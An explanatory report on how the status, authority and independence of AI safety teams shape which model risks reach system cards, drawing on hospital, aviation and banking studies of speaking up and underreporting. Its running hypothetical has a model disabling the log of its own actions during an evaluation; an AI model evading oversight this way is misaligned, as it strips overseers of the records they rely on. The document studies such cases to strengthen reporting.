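# How the Organizational Status of Safety Teams Shapes Which AI Model Risks Get Reported

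## What is a safety team's status, and at which points could it affect what is reported?

Companies that develop advanced AI models employ safety teams to test each new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, write up the results and advise managers on its release. Much of what governments and the public know about a model's risks comes from reports the company publishes, and those reports depend on what the safety team looked for, noticed and passed on. A safety team's status is the respect, prominence and influence that others in the company give it. Researchers who study hospitals, aviation and banking have long asked whether people of low status keep bad news to themselves. The same question arises at AI companies, where the people who find a problem often answer to the executives who want to release the model.

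In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is testing a model two days before her company plans to launch it. She gives it a routine maintenance job in a simulated computer network, and in 3 of 40 runs it switches off the log that records its actions. The cause might be something alarming in the model or a fault in her test setup, and she would need four more days to find out. Whether anyone outside the company hears about those three runs depends partly on the company's rules and partly on how seriously people there take someone in her job.

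### Status, formal authority and independence

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, a study of intensive care units for newborns, define status in much the same way, as the prominence, respect and influence a person has because of some characteristic, such as profession or education. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, a review of research on rank in organizations, define it more narrowly, as respect or admiration, which may then lead to influence. Separating the two is useful because if status includes influence, it is partly true by definition that people heed high-status teams. A test of whether status changes reporting has to measure status separately from reporting, for example by seniority or by how often colleagues ask for the team's opinion.

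Formal authority, by contrast, is the right under an organization's rules to make or block a decision, such as a model release. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes it from "real authority", which is effective control over what happens. A boss with too many decisions to study each one will approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes. A safety team with no vote on a launch could in practice decide it if the executive who has the vote always approves the team's recommendation.

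A team is independent when the people whose work it judges do not control its pay, promotions or reporting line. Bank supervisors have thought about this longer than AI companies have. A bank's risk department is a typical risk function, a team that finds, assesses and reports risks that other teams create. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international guidelines, *Corporate governance* (2026), list stature, independence, resources and access to the board as separate requirements for such a department. Under these guidelines, the department's staff should have no part in earning revenue, its head should report directly to the board, and only the board or its risk committee should approve the head's dismissal.

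The guidelines also show that these qualities can conflict. Some banks rotate staff between the business and the risk department, which raises the department's stature, but a risk manager who then oversees her old unit is judging decisions she helped to make. A chief risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans gains formal authority over them, but may later have to criticise a loan he approved. Some banks therefore let the officer veto loans but not vote for them.

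A safety team can easily have respect, formal power or independence without the other two. A famous safety researcher may have everyone's attention but no right to delay a release. A release committee may have that right but so little respect that product managers send it the paperwork the night before launch. Magee and Galinsky expect trouble in such cases, because power without respect looks undeserved. A safety lead may have both respect and a veto but lack independence because the head of product sets her bonus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is outside the companies, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a deployment.

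### Speaking up and keeping quiet

In research on employees who raise problems, voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and silence means withholding it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntary communication of concerns, suggestions or information about problems to someone higher in the organization. Silence in this sense requires having something to withhold, so an evaluator who never ran the test, or who ran it and saw nothing odd, is not being silent. Research on voice is therefore less useful for understanding her case.

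Psychological safety is a shared belief that people in a team can raise problems, questions and mistakes without being punished or humiliated. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced it as a property of teams. *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting* (Grailey, Murray and colleagues, 2021) quotes an older definition, from 1990, which concerned an individual's sense of being free from consequences to "self-image, status or career". The team version fits the evaluator better because she may talk freely among other safety staff but say very little in a launch meeting.

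A speak-up climate is what staff expect to happen when someone raises a concern. They may fear the consequences or doubt that anyone will act. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts risk management from older industries to AI developers, recommends a "speak-up culture" and defines it by the absence of fear. That definition leaves out employees who are not afraid but have stopped reporting because no one acted on their earlier reports. Grailey and colleagues account for this by describing a culture in which people trust the organization to act on a concern, whoever raises it.

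### From a risk to a published report

The public can learn of a risk from the company only if someone looks for it, recognises it, records it and escalates it, and the company publishes it. A safety team's low status could interfere with each step in a different way.

Looking mostly means running a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves dangerously. Time and access matter because such a test can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that a test may not reveal everything a system can do. A clean result after two days is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one after two weeks, though both may look alike in a report. A team with little status may get the finished model late, or less computing power than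 it asked for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the launch date holds. Outside evaluators face similar limits, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports of developers who restrict their access and demand very fast results. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such access would help with looking but would not give anyone the right to stop a release.

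Effort matters at this step too, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why it might depend on status. In the model, a subordinate who investigates a problem learns the best option with probability *e*, and the boss learns it separately with probability *E*. An informed boss follows her own preference, so the subordinate's proposal is adopted only when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability *e*(1 − *E*). The more often the boss decides for herself, the less the subordinate gains from investigating. An evaluator who expects the launch to go ahead whatever she finds has a similar reason to stop early, although professional pride may keep her looking.

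An evaluator needs confidence to recognise a risk from ambiguous evidence, such as three odd runs in forty that might be noise. Nembhard and Edmondson, drawing on earlier research, describe how people of low status underrate their own contribution and defer to those above them. An evaluator who assumes that the model's engineers know better may accept the first innocent explanation they offer. Even a clear result needs interpretation, because capability tests measure what a model can do and not the risk it poses, a gap that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* stresses. Someone has to argue from the capability to the risk and be willing to defend that argument.

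When the evaluator records the finding, her status may affect her wording. Nembhard and Edmondson note that people tend to be more apologetic and indirect when speaking to someone of higher status. "The model disabled its own log" and "some runs showed logging irregularities" describe the same event, but a busy manager will act only on the first. Where she records the finding also matters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, argues that documentation works as a safety practice only when teams use it to work out problems, not when they fill it in afterwards as a formality.

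Escalation means passing the finding upward to someone with the authority to act on it. People may not escalate because they fear the consequences or think it would be futile. The Basel guidelines try to reduce fear by recommending that banks let staff raise concerns confidentially and without reprisal, and they allow the chief risk officer to meet the board without executives present. Aghion and Tirole add a third, strategic motive for keeping quiet. A subordinate whose goals differ enough from his boss's may share less because he worries about what a well-informed boss will do. For example, an evaluator might hold back the details of a test if she suspects that management would drop the test in response.

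Companies usually publish their findings in a system card, a safety report issued with a model that describes its tests and their results. (Some companies and laws say "model card".) A safety team's status can affect who drafts the card, who may cut a paragraph, and whether the evaluator sees the final text. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. A California law, SB 53, sets a minimum for what large developers must disclose. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and model cards that summarise their assessments of those risks and the part that third parties played. The company can still choose how much detail the summary gives about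 a result seen in three of forty runs.

Incident disclosure, a separate channel, means telling those affected, a regulator or the public about harm or a near miss involving a model. Under SB 53, large developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, to the state within 15 days of discovery, and sooner if lives are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get the contents of these reports through records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may have trade secrets blacked out.

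### How the losses multiply

To illustrate how the steps combine, suppose a company's models carry 100 real risks and each step has the chance of success listed in the table, given that the step before it succeeded. These numbers are all made up.

| Step | What low status could change | Chance | Risks left | Risks left if escalation rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks for the risk | Time and access | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
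| Recognises it | Confidence | 0.7 | 63 | 63 |
| Records it | Wording | 0.9 | 57 | 57 |
| Escalates it | Fear or futility | 0.5 | 28 | 45 |
| The company publishes it | Editing | 0.8 | 23 | 36 |

Multiplying the five chances (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) gives about 0.23, so the public learns of about 23 risks in 100. Raising the chance of escalation alone from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase this to about 36. Even perfect escalation would give only about 45, because about 43 risks would already have been lost at one of the three earlier steps: looking for the risk, recognising it and writing it down. If lower status cut each of the five chances by just a tenth of its value, the public would learn of about 13 risks instead of 23.

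A reader of the published report sees only the 23 risks. Swapping the first and fourth chances, so that staff look for only half of the risks but escalate nine in ten of those they record, still leaves 23. The first company needs to make it easier to pass bad news upward, but the second would gain little from that and needs more testing. The reader cannot tell which company produced the report, or even whether 77 risks are missing, since a company with only 23 risks and flawless reporting would publish the same number. Telling these cases apart would require internal material, such as test plans, tickets and early drafts of the card.

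The arithmetic counts only real risks, but easier escalation would also send more false alarms upward. It also leaves out that a company may fix a problem before release and never mention it, which makes the public record less complete but does not reduce safety. The steps may also affect one another, since an evaluator who sees that findings get through has more reason to look for the next one. Higher status may not always help. Colleagues may be slow to question a prestigious team's mistaken all-clear, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team censor their own doubts.

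Most of the direct evidence on how status affects reporting comes from other industries, and few studies examine AI companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) interviewed practitioners of responsible AI, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studied ethics workers in technology companies. Both appeared before the UK institute opened in November 2023, and neither was designed to trace how a test result gets from an evaluator to a system card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice is limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting.

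Researchers also struggle to get people to talk. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people, many through personal connections, to ask how they deal with hazards in their work, and eight agreed to speak. The researchers suspected the subject was sensitive because knowledge of a risk can bring legal liability. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first to make sure they had approval to answer them.

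## What do hospital studies show about status, silence and error reports?

Hospitals are a good place to study status because their hierarchy is steep and widely understood. Surgeons have more prestige than other specialists, physicians more than nurses, and nurses more than physical therapists. Yet nurses and therapists often spend more time with patients than physicians do, and may be the first to notice a problem. A nurse who doubts a physician's order is in a similar position to an AI evaluator who doubts a model that senior colleagues want to launch.

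### How rank affects who speaks

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues set out in the early 1970s, explains how groups turn rank into beliefs about ability. People who share a task want to know whose judgment to trust, and often they have little to judge by except each other's visible characteristics. Nembhard and Edmondson explain that some of these, such as medical training, are clues to how well a person will do the task. Others, such as age or gender, affect expectations in many settings, whether or not they are relevant.

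Because of these expectations, colleagues ask high-ranked members for their opinion more often and give them the benefit of the doubt, so these members get used to offering their views. Low-ranked members speak less, and the group gives less weight to what they say. This tends to reinforce the ranking, because a group that listens mostly to physicians will hear most of its good ideas from physicians. In this account, a nurse may stay silent because she thinks her observation is worth little, even if she isn't afraid to speak.

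Deferring to rank works well when rank matches knowledge. On a ward it matches only partly, because physicians know more medicine, while nurses and therapists know more about the patient's daily care. Nembhard and Edmondson cite a content analysis of American malpractice cases, which found that physicians had ignored important information from nurses and that nurses had withheld information physicians needed for a diagnosis. These cases show that giving a warning is not always enough, but they cannot show how common either failure is, because they include only care in which something went wrong.

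A profession's standing can also change. When some hospitals set up specialised AIDS units, the nurses there gained status relative to the physicians. Linda Aiken and Douglas Sloane, who studied the change, attributed it to a greater appreciation of what the nurses knew.

### Fear and futility

Even people who think their information matters may keep quiet out of fear or a sense of futility. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies and found both reasons. Health workers feared reprisals, conflict with colleagues and looking incompetent. They also held back when they expected no one to act. Nurses in one of the studies saw raising a concern as risky and of little benefit. The two reasons call for different remedies. People who are afraid need protection and people who have given up need to see reports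 acted on, so a hospital that provides only one of these will still miss some concerns.

Formal rank does not by itself determine who is afraid to challenge whom. In one study reviewed by Okuyama and colleagues, some junior physicians found it hard to refuse requests from experienced "power nurses" whose help they relied on, even when they strongly disagreed. In another, nurses questioned physicians only under certain conditions, such as when hospital policy openly supported them.

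People often judge the danger of speaking up by unspoken rules rather than evidence about their current boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five such rules in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011): a boss will take criticism of a project personally, you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem, you must not go over your boss's head, you must not embarrass your boss in front of others, and speaking up will hurt your career. Someone who takes these rules for granted may stay quiet under a manager who would have welcomed the news. The rule about solid data would be especially harmful in safety testing, where an early warning is likely to look like three odd runs in forty, with no proof or solution.

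A survey at several Turkish hospitals offers some support for the idea that rank affects error reporting through fear. According to *The mediating role of power distance and fear of negative evaluation*, about 52% of respondents had some exposure to medical errors, but only 4.5% had a positive attitude toward reporting them. "Power distance", the acceptance of inequality between ranks, was statistically linked to attitudes toward reporting through fear of a bad evaluation. This indirect effect was modest, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which of these came first.

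*Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) provides evidence on futility from a survey of staff at six Swiss hospitals. In the previous four weeks, a quarter of the 817 respondents had chosen at least once not to raise a specific safety concern, and about 13% had stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented an incident. The table gives average answers by profession.

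| Question | Scale | Nurses | Doctors | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often did you have concerns or notice errors? | 1 (never) to 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| How often did you speak up? | 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| How often did you hold back? | 1 to 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| It is difficult to bring up safety concerns | 1 (disagree) to 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| I get discouraged because nothing changes | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

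Nurses noticed more to be concerned about than doctors did, and they both spoke up and held back more often, so neither frequency alone shows which profession is more willing to speak. Managers and other staff are easier to compare because they reported similar numbers of concerns. Managers spoke up a little more (2.1 against 1.9) and held back a little less (1.2 against 1.3).

Nurses and doctors differed most clearly on whether speaking up changed anything. Nurses were noticeably more likely to feel that nothing changed, although on average even they disagreed with that view. The differences in how hard the two groups found it to raise a concern were small enough to be due to chance. Nurses also rated their supervisors' reactions to concerns lower than doctors did, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Only 23% of the staff invited took part, and people who had given up on raising concerns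 might also have been less likely to answer the survey.

The gap between professions is not universal. *Patient Safety Culture* reports that physicians at Kien An Hospital in Vietnam gave significantly more positive answers than nurses and allied staff on only one aspect of safety culture, feedback and communication about errors (86% positive against 75%). That difference matters because staff need feedback to learn whether a report achieved anything. Feeling unheard also does not always lead to silence. Nurses in a Slovak study, *Putting patients first*, complained that physicians paid too little attention to their requests for help, but they also felt strongly responsible for their patients, which may have moved some of them to speak anyway.

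All this makes it risky to infer people's reasons from their behaviour. O'Donovan, De Brún and McAuliffe (2021), in *Healthcare Professionals Experience of Psychological Safety, Voice, and Silence*, warn that employees who speak up often may not feel safe, and that those who stay quiet may have reasons other than fear. A company that hears few concerns from its safety team would have to ask the team why.

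### Who gets credit for speaking up

Staff who think nobody will listen are sometimes right. In *Who Gets Credit for Input?*, Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015) studied whose contributions supervisors recognised among 693 employees in 89 units of credit unions, which are member-owned banks. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to those from the ethnic majority, those who worked full-time and those at the centre of informal networks. Some lower-status groups spoke up more than others, but this did not close the gap in credit. The gap carried through to performance evaluations a year later.

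The finding suggests how low status could make employees feel that speaking up is futile, even if no one threatens them. If a part-time employee raises a problem, but her supervisor hardly notices and her evaluation does not improve, she has less reason to raise the next one. However, full-time staff and people at the centre of a network may deserve some of the extra credit they get for speaking up equally often, because they may know more about what is going on.

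An experiment can remove that doubt by holding the message constant. In *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, Weiss, Morrison and Szyld (2023) wrote a case about a car-crash victim with low blood oxygen. A nurse on the team thinks he needs a breathing tube before he goes for a scan. She tells the physicians in one version and keeps it to herself in the other. The researchers randomly assigned one version to each of 101 physicians and nurses in a US hospital's emergency department. They then asked the participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much the nurse's behaviour had helped the team make the right decision.

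The nurse who spoke scored 5.6 on average and the silent one 4.7. Physicians who felt safer than most in their own department scored the outspoken nurse about 2.5 points above the silent one, while those who felt less safe than most saw no difference. Much of this difference between the physicians came from how they judged silence. In the simplest version of the analysis, each extra point of psychological safety lowered the silent nurse's score by 0.7 and raised the outspoken nurse's by only 0.3.

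Weiss and colleagues found no significant difference between how physicians and nurses judged the nurse who raised the concern, but only 26 nurses took part. A more important limit is that the speaker was a nurse in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether a physician would have got more credit for the same suggestion. It does suggest that the mood of the audience matters as well as the speaker's rank. Product managers who are afraid to delay a launch may be less receptive to an evaluator's concerns.

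### Twenty-three intensive care units for newborns

The best-known test of whether low-status staff feel less safe is Nembhard and Edmondson's study of a group of North American hospitals that were working together to improve the care of premature and sick newborns. They visited four intensive care units to develop a questionnaire, then invited the other 40 in the group to take part, and 23 agreed. Between July 2003 and May 2004, 1,440 staff answered. The comparison of professions used 100 physicians, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists, who help patients breathe.

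Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about psychological safety, such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues". Nurses and therapists also rated the leader inclusiveness of the physicians in charge, meaning what leaders say and do to invite and appreciate others' contributions. The researchers excluded physicians as raters because leaders may think themselves inclusive even when others disagree.

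Physicians felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The paper reports the differences as t statistics of −0.33 (p < 0.001) and −0.11 (p = 0.02), but t statistics that small would have much higher p-values. The figures are probably differences on the scale used in the analysis, a reversed logarithm on which a lower number means more safety. The published correlation between being a physician and psychological safety was 0.14, and the standard deviations were 0.27 and 1.08 respectively. Physicians therefore scored about 0.14 × 1.08 / 0.27, or 0.56 points, higher than everyone else on a seven-point scale with an average of 5.3.

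Half a point is a real but modest difference, and its size varied significantly between units (p < 0.001). In some units the professions felt about equally safe, while in others they differed widely. The published figures imply that the unit accounted for about 12% of the variation in how safe people felt, whereas being a physician or not accounted for about 2%. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of the unit, because only 8% of respondents were physicians and so small a group cannot account for much of the total variation. Even so, a nurse's unit would have been a better predictor of her answer than her profession.

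Nembhard and Edmondson attribute part of the variation to leaders. Where nurses and therapists rated their physicians as more inclusive, the gap in psychological safety between them and the physicians was smaller (p = 0.02), mainly because the lower-status staff felt safer. Across the 23 units, each additional point of leader inclusiveness was associated with 0.53 more points of psychological safety. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the differences in average psychological safety between units.

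The test of the narrowing gap is weaker than it looks. It has 18 degrees of freedom, where a straight-line trend between two status groups would need one, which implies that the analysis treated each distinct inclusiveness score as a separate category. Because the 23 units had nearly as many distinct scores, this comes close to testing again whether the gap varies between units. The claim that the gap shrinks as inclusiveness rises therefore depends on the plotted pattern, which is based on few physicians, about four per unit on average.

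The study's final outcome was engagement in quality improvement, which the researchers measured with statements such as "In the coming year, I would like to be very involved". Each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 0.62 more points of engagement. Workload, measured as staff per bed, had no significant effect. Each extra point of leader inclusiveness predicted 0.41 more points of engagement, but this fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for psychological safety. Nembhard and Edmondson conclude that inclusive leaders raise engagement by making people feel safe.

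The survey can't establish that conclusion because it measured everything at once, and engaged teams might have made their leaders more welcoming rather than the reverse. Only experiments that change how leaders behave could show cause and effect. The same nurses and therapists also rated their leaders, how safe they felt and their own engagement, so contented respondents may have scored all three highly. Only 46% of the staff contacted replied, and the researchers worry that those who felt least safe were the least likely to answer, which would make some units look better than they were.

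The study has two further limits that matter for AI companies. First, it used profession as a measure of status, but physicians have more formal authority, pay and training than nurses, as well as more respect. It therefore cannot show that giving nurses more respect alone would close the gap. Second, it measured whether people wanted to be involved in improvement projects and did not count reports. Someone who wants to be involved may still be unwilling to tell a superior that he has made a mistake, and even less willing to file a report that others can read.

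*The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a review of research on nursing teams, links low psychological safety to silence, underreporting and concealed errors. Few researchers have checked such links against objective records. For *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for quantitative studies that did so and included only nine papers.

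### Why good teams can seem to make more mistakes

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) was an early attempt to use an objective outcome. Edmondson set out to show that better-run hospital units make fewer drug errors, but the result was not what she expected. For six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units of two hospitals by reviewing patients' charts, visiting each unit daily and collecting confidential written reports from staff. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about how their unit worked. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days.

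Hospital units whose staff thought highly of the nurse manager's coaching tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Good relationships within the unit had the same correlation with error rates. Sicker patients don't seem to explain the pattern, because adjusting for the severity of illness made the relationship slightly stronger. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake did not follow the pattern, which counts against the idea that these units simply had patients more prone to trouble with drugs.

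Edmondson concluded that the well-run units were more willing to report errors. A colleague who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates observed each unit and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

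A difference between two correlations also fits this explanation. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, too low to distinguish from zero, with errors that chart review also found. Good leadership apparently revealed more errors mainly when staff could choose whether to report them.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because with only eight units the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with error rates, which was not significant by the paper's threshold. Edmondson acknowledged that the data could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected, so well-run units may have made fewer errors, more, or about the same number. The study examined leadership and openness, and did not compare people of different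 status.

If frightened staff report fewer errors, the units that most need help may look the safest, and a manager who rewards low error counts will also be rewarding staff for staying silent. The same would apply to an AI company that boasted of how few concerns its evaluators had raised.

### How much harm goes unreported

In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events. Reviewers looked for harm in the records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, then checked whether the hospitals knew of it. Staff did not think they had to report 61% of the events, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

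Fear or futility could easily explain the 25%. The 61% looks more like staff not recognising that an event was reportable, which encouraging them to speak would not fix. But the explanations came from hospital administrators, who may not have known that a nurse had been afraid, or may not have wanted to say so. Staff may also decide that a vague rule doesn't cover an awkward case because that is convenient.

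HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examined the question again in 2025 and found that hospitals had missed about half of harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear from their answers whether they had captured the other 16%.

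Progress since 2012 is hard to judge, because the newer figure covers any way a hospital might notice harm, while the older one covered only incident reports. Hospitals had caught most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. They were no more likely to capture lasting or serious harm than temporary harm. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they saw them as known side effects or complications. Only 8% of the missed events were ones that the hospitals said their systems should have caught.

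Hospitals also often failed to investigate or report the events they had captured. Of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough detail, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes in response to 11. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 events to federal or state authorities but reported only five. A legal duty to disclose therefore does not guarantee disclosure, even in an industry with decades of practice.

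None of these figures compares high-status staff with low-status staff, so they don't show how much of the underreporting is due to status. They do suggest that how an organization defines a reportable error deserves as much attention as whether staff are willing to speak up. An AI company that defines dangerous results narrowly could record very few of them, even if its evaluators are confident and outspoken.

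### Telling a careful unit from a quiet one

Suppose unit A makes 40 errors in a year and its staff report a quarter of them, while unit B makes 20 and its staff report 80%. Unit A files 10 reports and unit B files 16, so a manager who sees only the reports will conclude that B is more dangerous, although it makes half as many errors. Comparing each unit with its own past can mislead in the same way. If A cut its errors to 30 and its staff reported half of them, its reports would rise from 10 to 15, and A would look less safe although it had improved on both counts.

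The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share reported, so the manager needs another measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose reviewers check the patients' records and find half of all errors, whether or not anyone reported them.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made (unknown to the manager) | 40 | 20 |
| Reports filed | 10 | 16 |
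| Errors found by record review | 20 | 10 |
| Of those, already reported | 5 | 8 |
| Estimated share reported | 5/20 = 25% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Estimated errors (reports ÷ share) | 10/0.25 = 40 | 16/0.8 = 20 |

The review finds twice as many errors in A as in B, which reverses the manager's conclusion. The share of these errors that staff had reported is an estimate of the share of all errors they report. Dividing the number of reported errors by that share gives an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

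The calculation works only if the reviewers are equally likely to find reported and unreported errors. In a fearful unit they may not be, because a nurse who hides a mistake from her manager may also leave it out of the chart. Suppose the reviewers in unit A find 8 of the 10 reported errors but only 12 of the 30 unreported ones. They still find 20 in total, but 8 of those were reported, so the calculation implies that staff report 40% of their errors and make 25 rather than the true 40. Unit A now looks only slightly worse than B, because the method underestimates errors in units where staff leave them out of the chart.

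Record review also takes a lot of work and misses some kinds of error. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* compared staff reports at a psychiatric hospital with a review of 31 patients' records, which covered 1,448 patient-days. The reviewers could not find dispensing errors in the records, because someone has to catch those as they happen. Real-time monitoring of patients can fill some of these gaps. So can an outside observer who, like the one in the 1996 study, does not know how many errors each unit has reported.

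The closest equivalent of a patient's chart at an AI company is the stored record of each test run. A second team could sample these records and count how many worrying results the evaluators had reported. The test system would have to keep its own copy of the records, because the model switched off the log a reviewer would want to read in the three odd runs out of forty.

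## Why do aircraft mechanics and inspectors leave problems unreported?

When a mechanic finishes a job on an airliner, someone with the right licence signs a record to certify the work, and for some jobs a second engineer inspects it. Meanwhile, the airline wants its aircraft back, because delays are expensive. In the 1990s, a maintenance delay cost an airline about US$10,000 an hour on average, according to a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2001). A mechanic who reports a fault just before departure causes an immediate, visible cost to prevent an accident that probably wouldn't have happened anyway. An AI evaluator who asks for four more days before a launch is in much the same position.

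The second check catches mistakes only if the inspector looks at the work. Suppose mechanics make a mistake in 100 of 10,000 jobs, and a careful inspector catches 90 of them, leaving 10. If he signs for one job in five without looking, he misses all 20 mistakes in those jobs and 8 of the 80 in the jobs he inspects, leaving 28. The records would look the same in both cases, because every job has two signatures.

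### The hangar and the cockpit

Hobbs and Williamson point out in *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey* that much of the research on human error in aviation has concerned pilots. Speaking up in a cockpit usually means a junior pilot challenging a captain, often within seconds, about a danger to them both. A mechanic's mistake may be found on someone else's shift or after the aircraft has left, and whoever finds it can often fix it without telling anyone. Airlines also use recorded data to monitor routine flights, but they have mostly judged maintenance by audit findings, reported events and accidents, according to *The development and deployment of a maintenance operations safety survey*, by Marie Langer and Graham Braithwaite of Cranfield University.

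Airlines began training pilots in communication and teamwork in the 1970s. The ATSB found that maintenance staff generally got no such training and that, unlike pilots, they had no set limits on their working hours. About 70% of the engineers it surveyed had worked more than 12 hours in a single shift in the previous year, and over 15% had worked more than 18.

Rank can also keep people in a hangar from speaking up. One engineer vaguely remembered noticing that a colleague had not secured an oil line properly, but said nothing because he worked on electrical systems and his comments on engines were "unwelcome/unheeded". Another recalled a captain who interrupted the final inspection twice to ask how much longer it would take. The ground crew missed an open hatch, and the aircraft had to turn back when it failed to pressurise. The engineer blamed inexperience and "too much respect for the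 Captain's authority". These are anecdotes, and the survey did not measure status.

### What engineers leave out of the record

In late 1998, the bureau's predecessor sent the survey to about 4,600 licensed engineers in Australia, and 1,359 (29%) replied. They could describe a safety incident, and 610 did. They also went through a list of 48 shortcuts and mistakes. The table shows how often respondents said they had done five of these in the last year or so, based on the full results in Hobbs and Williamson. The percentages don't add up to 100% because a few people answered "not relevant".

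| Action | Never | Very rarely | Occasionally or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected another engineer's error without recording it, to keep them out of trouble | 33% | 36% | 28% |
| Ignored a minor defect because fixing it would have delayed an aircraft | 21% | 33% | 44% |
| Signed for someone else's job without checking it | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| Left a small job undocumented | 12% | 29% | 59% |
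| Skipped a required check or engine run for lack of time | 66% | 21% | 10% |

About 63% of the engineers surveyed had covered for a colleague at least once, though more than half of them said they did it very rarely. The figure doesn't measure how many errors go unreported. Because the question specified the motive, the survey also cannot show how loyalty compares with other reasons for leaving something out. Engineers left small jobs undocumented even more often, and that question didn't mention anyone who might get into trouble, so some of the missing paperwork probably reflects haste or convenience.

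The wish to protect a colleague differs from the fear and futility that hospital staff described. An engineer may feel safe himself and expect managers to act on his report, but keep quiet because they would act against his friend. Giving him more respect or a more senior title would not remove this reason for silence. For the same reason, an AI evaluator who found that a colleague's faulty test had produced a clean result might quietly rerun it instead of reporting the fault.

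The seriousness of an incident also affected whether it was reported. Engineers said that 88% of the incidents that damaged an aircraft had led to an official report, compared with about half of the less serious ones, such as errors that someone caught and corrected. They chose which incidents to describe, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The pattern makes sense, because damage to an aircraft is harder to hide than an error that has already been corrected.

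One engineer disconnected a plug against the manual's instructions and left a movable work stand nearby to remind himself to reconnect it. Someone moved the stand, and he remembered the plug only when he got home. A discreet phone call to a colleague solved the problem but did nothing to stop the next engineer from relying on the same kind of reminder. Earlier research by the bureau's predecessor had found that most maintenance incidents followed similar ones. In another case, an engineer working in the dark removed half of a special tool from an aircraft without noticing the other half. It was found when the pilot tested the controls, and someone then painted the tool bright red and white.

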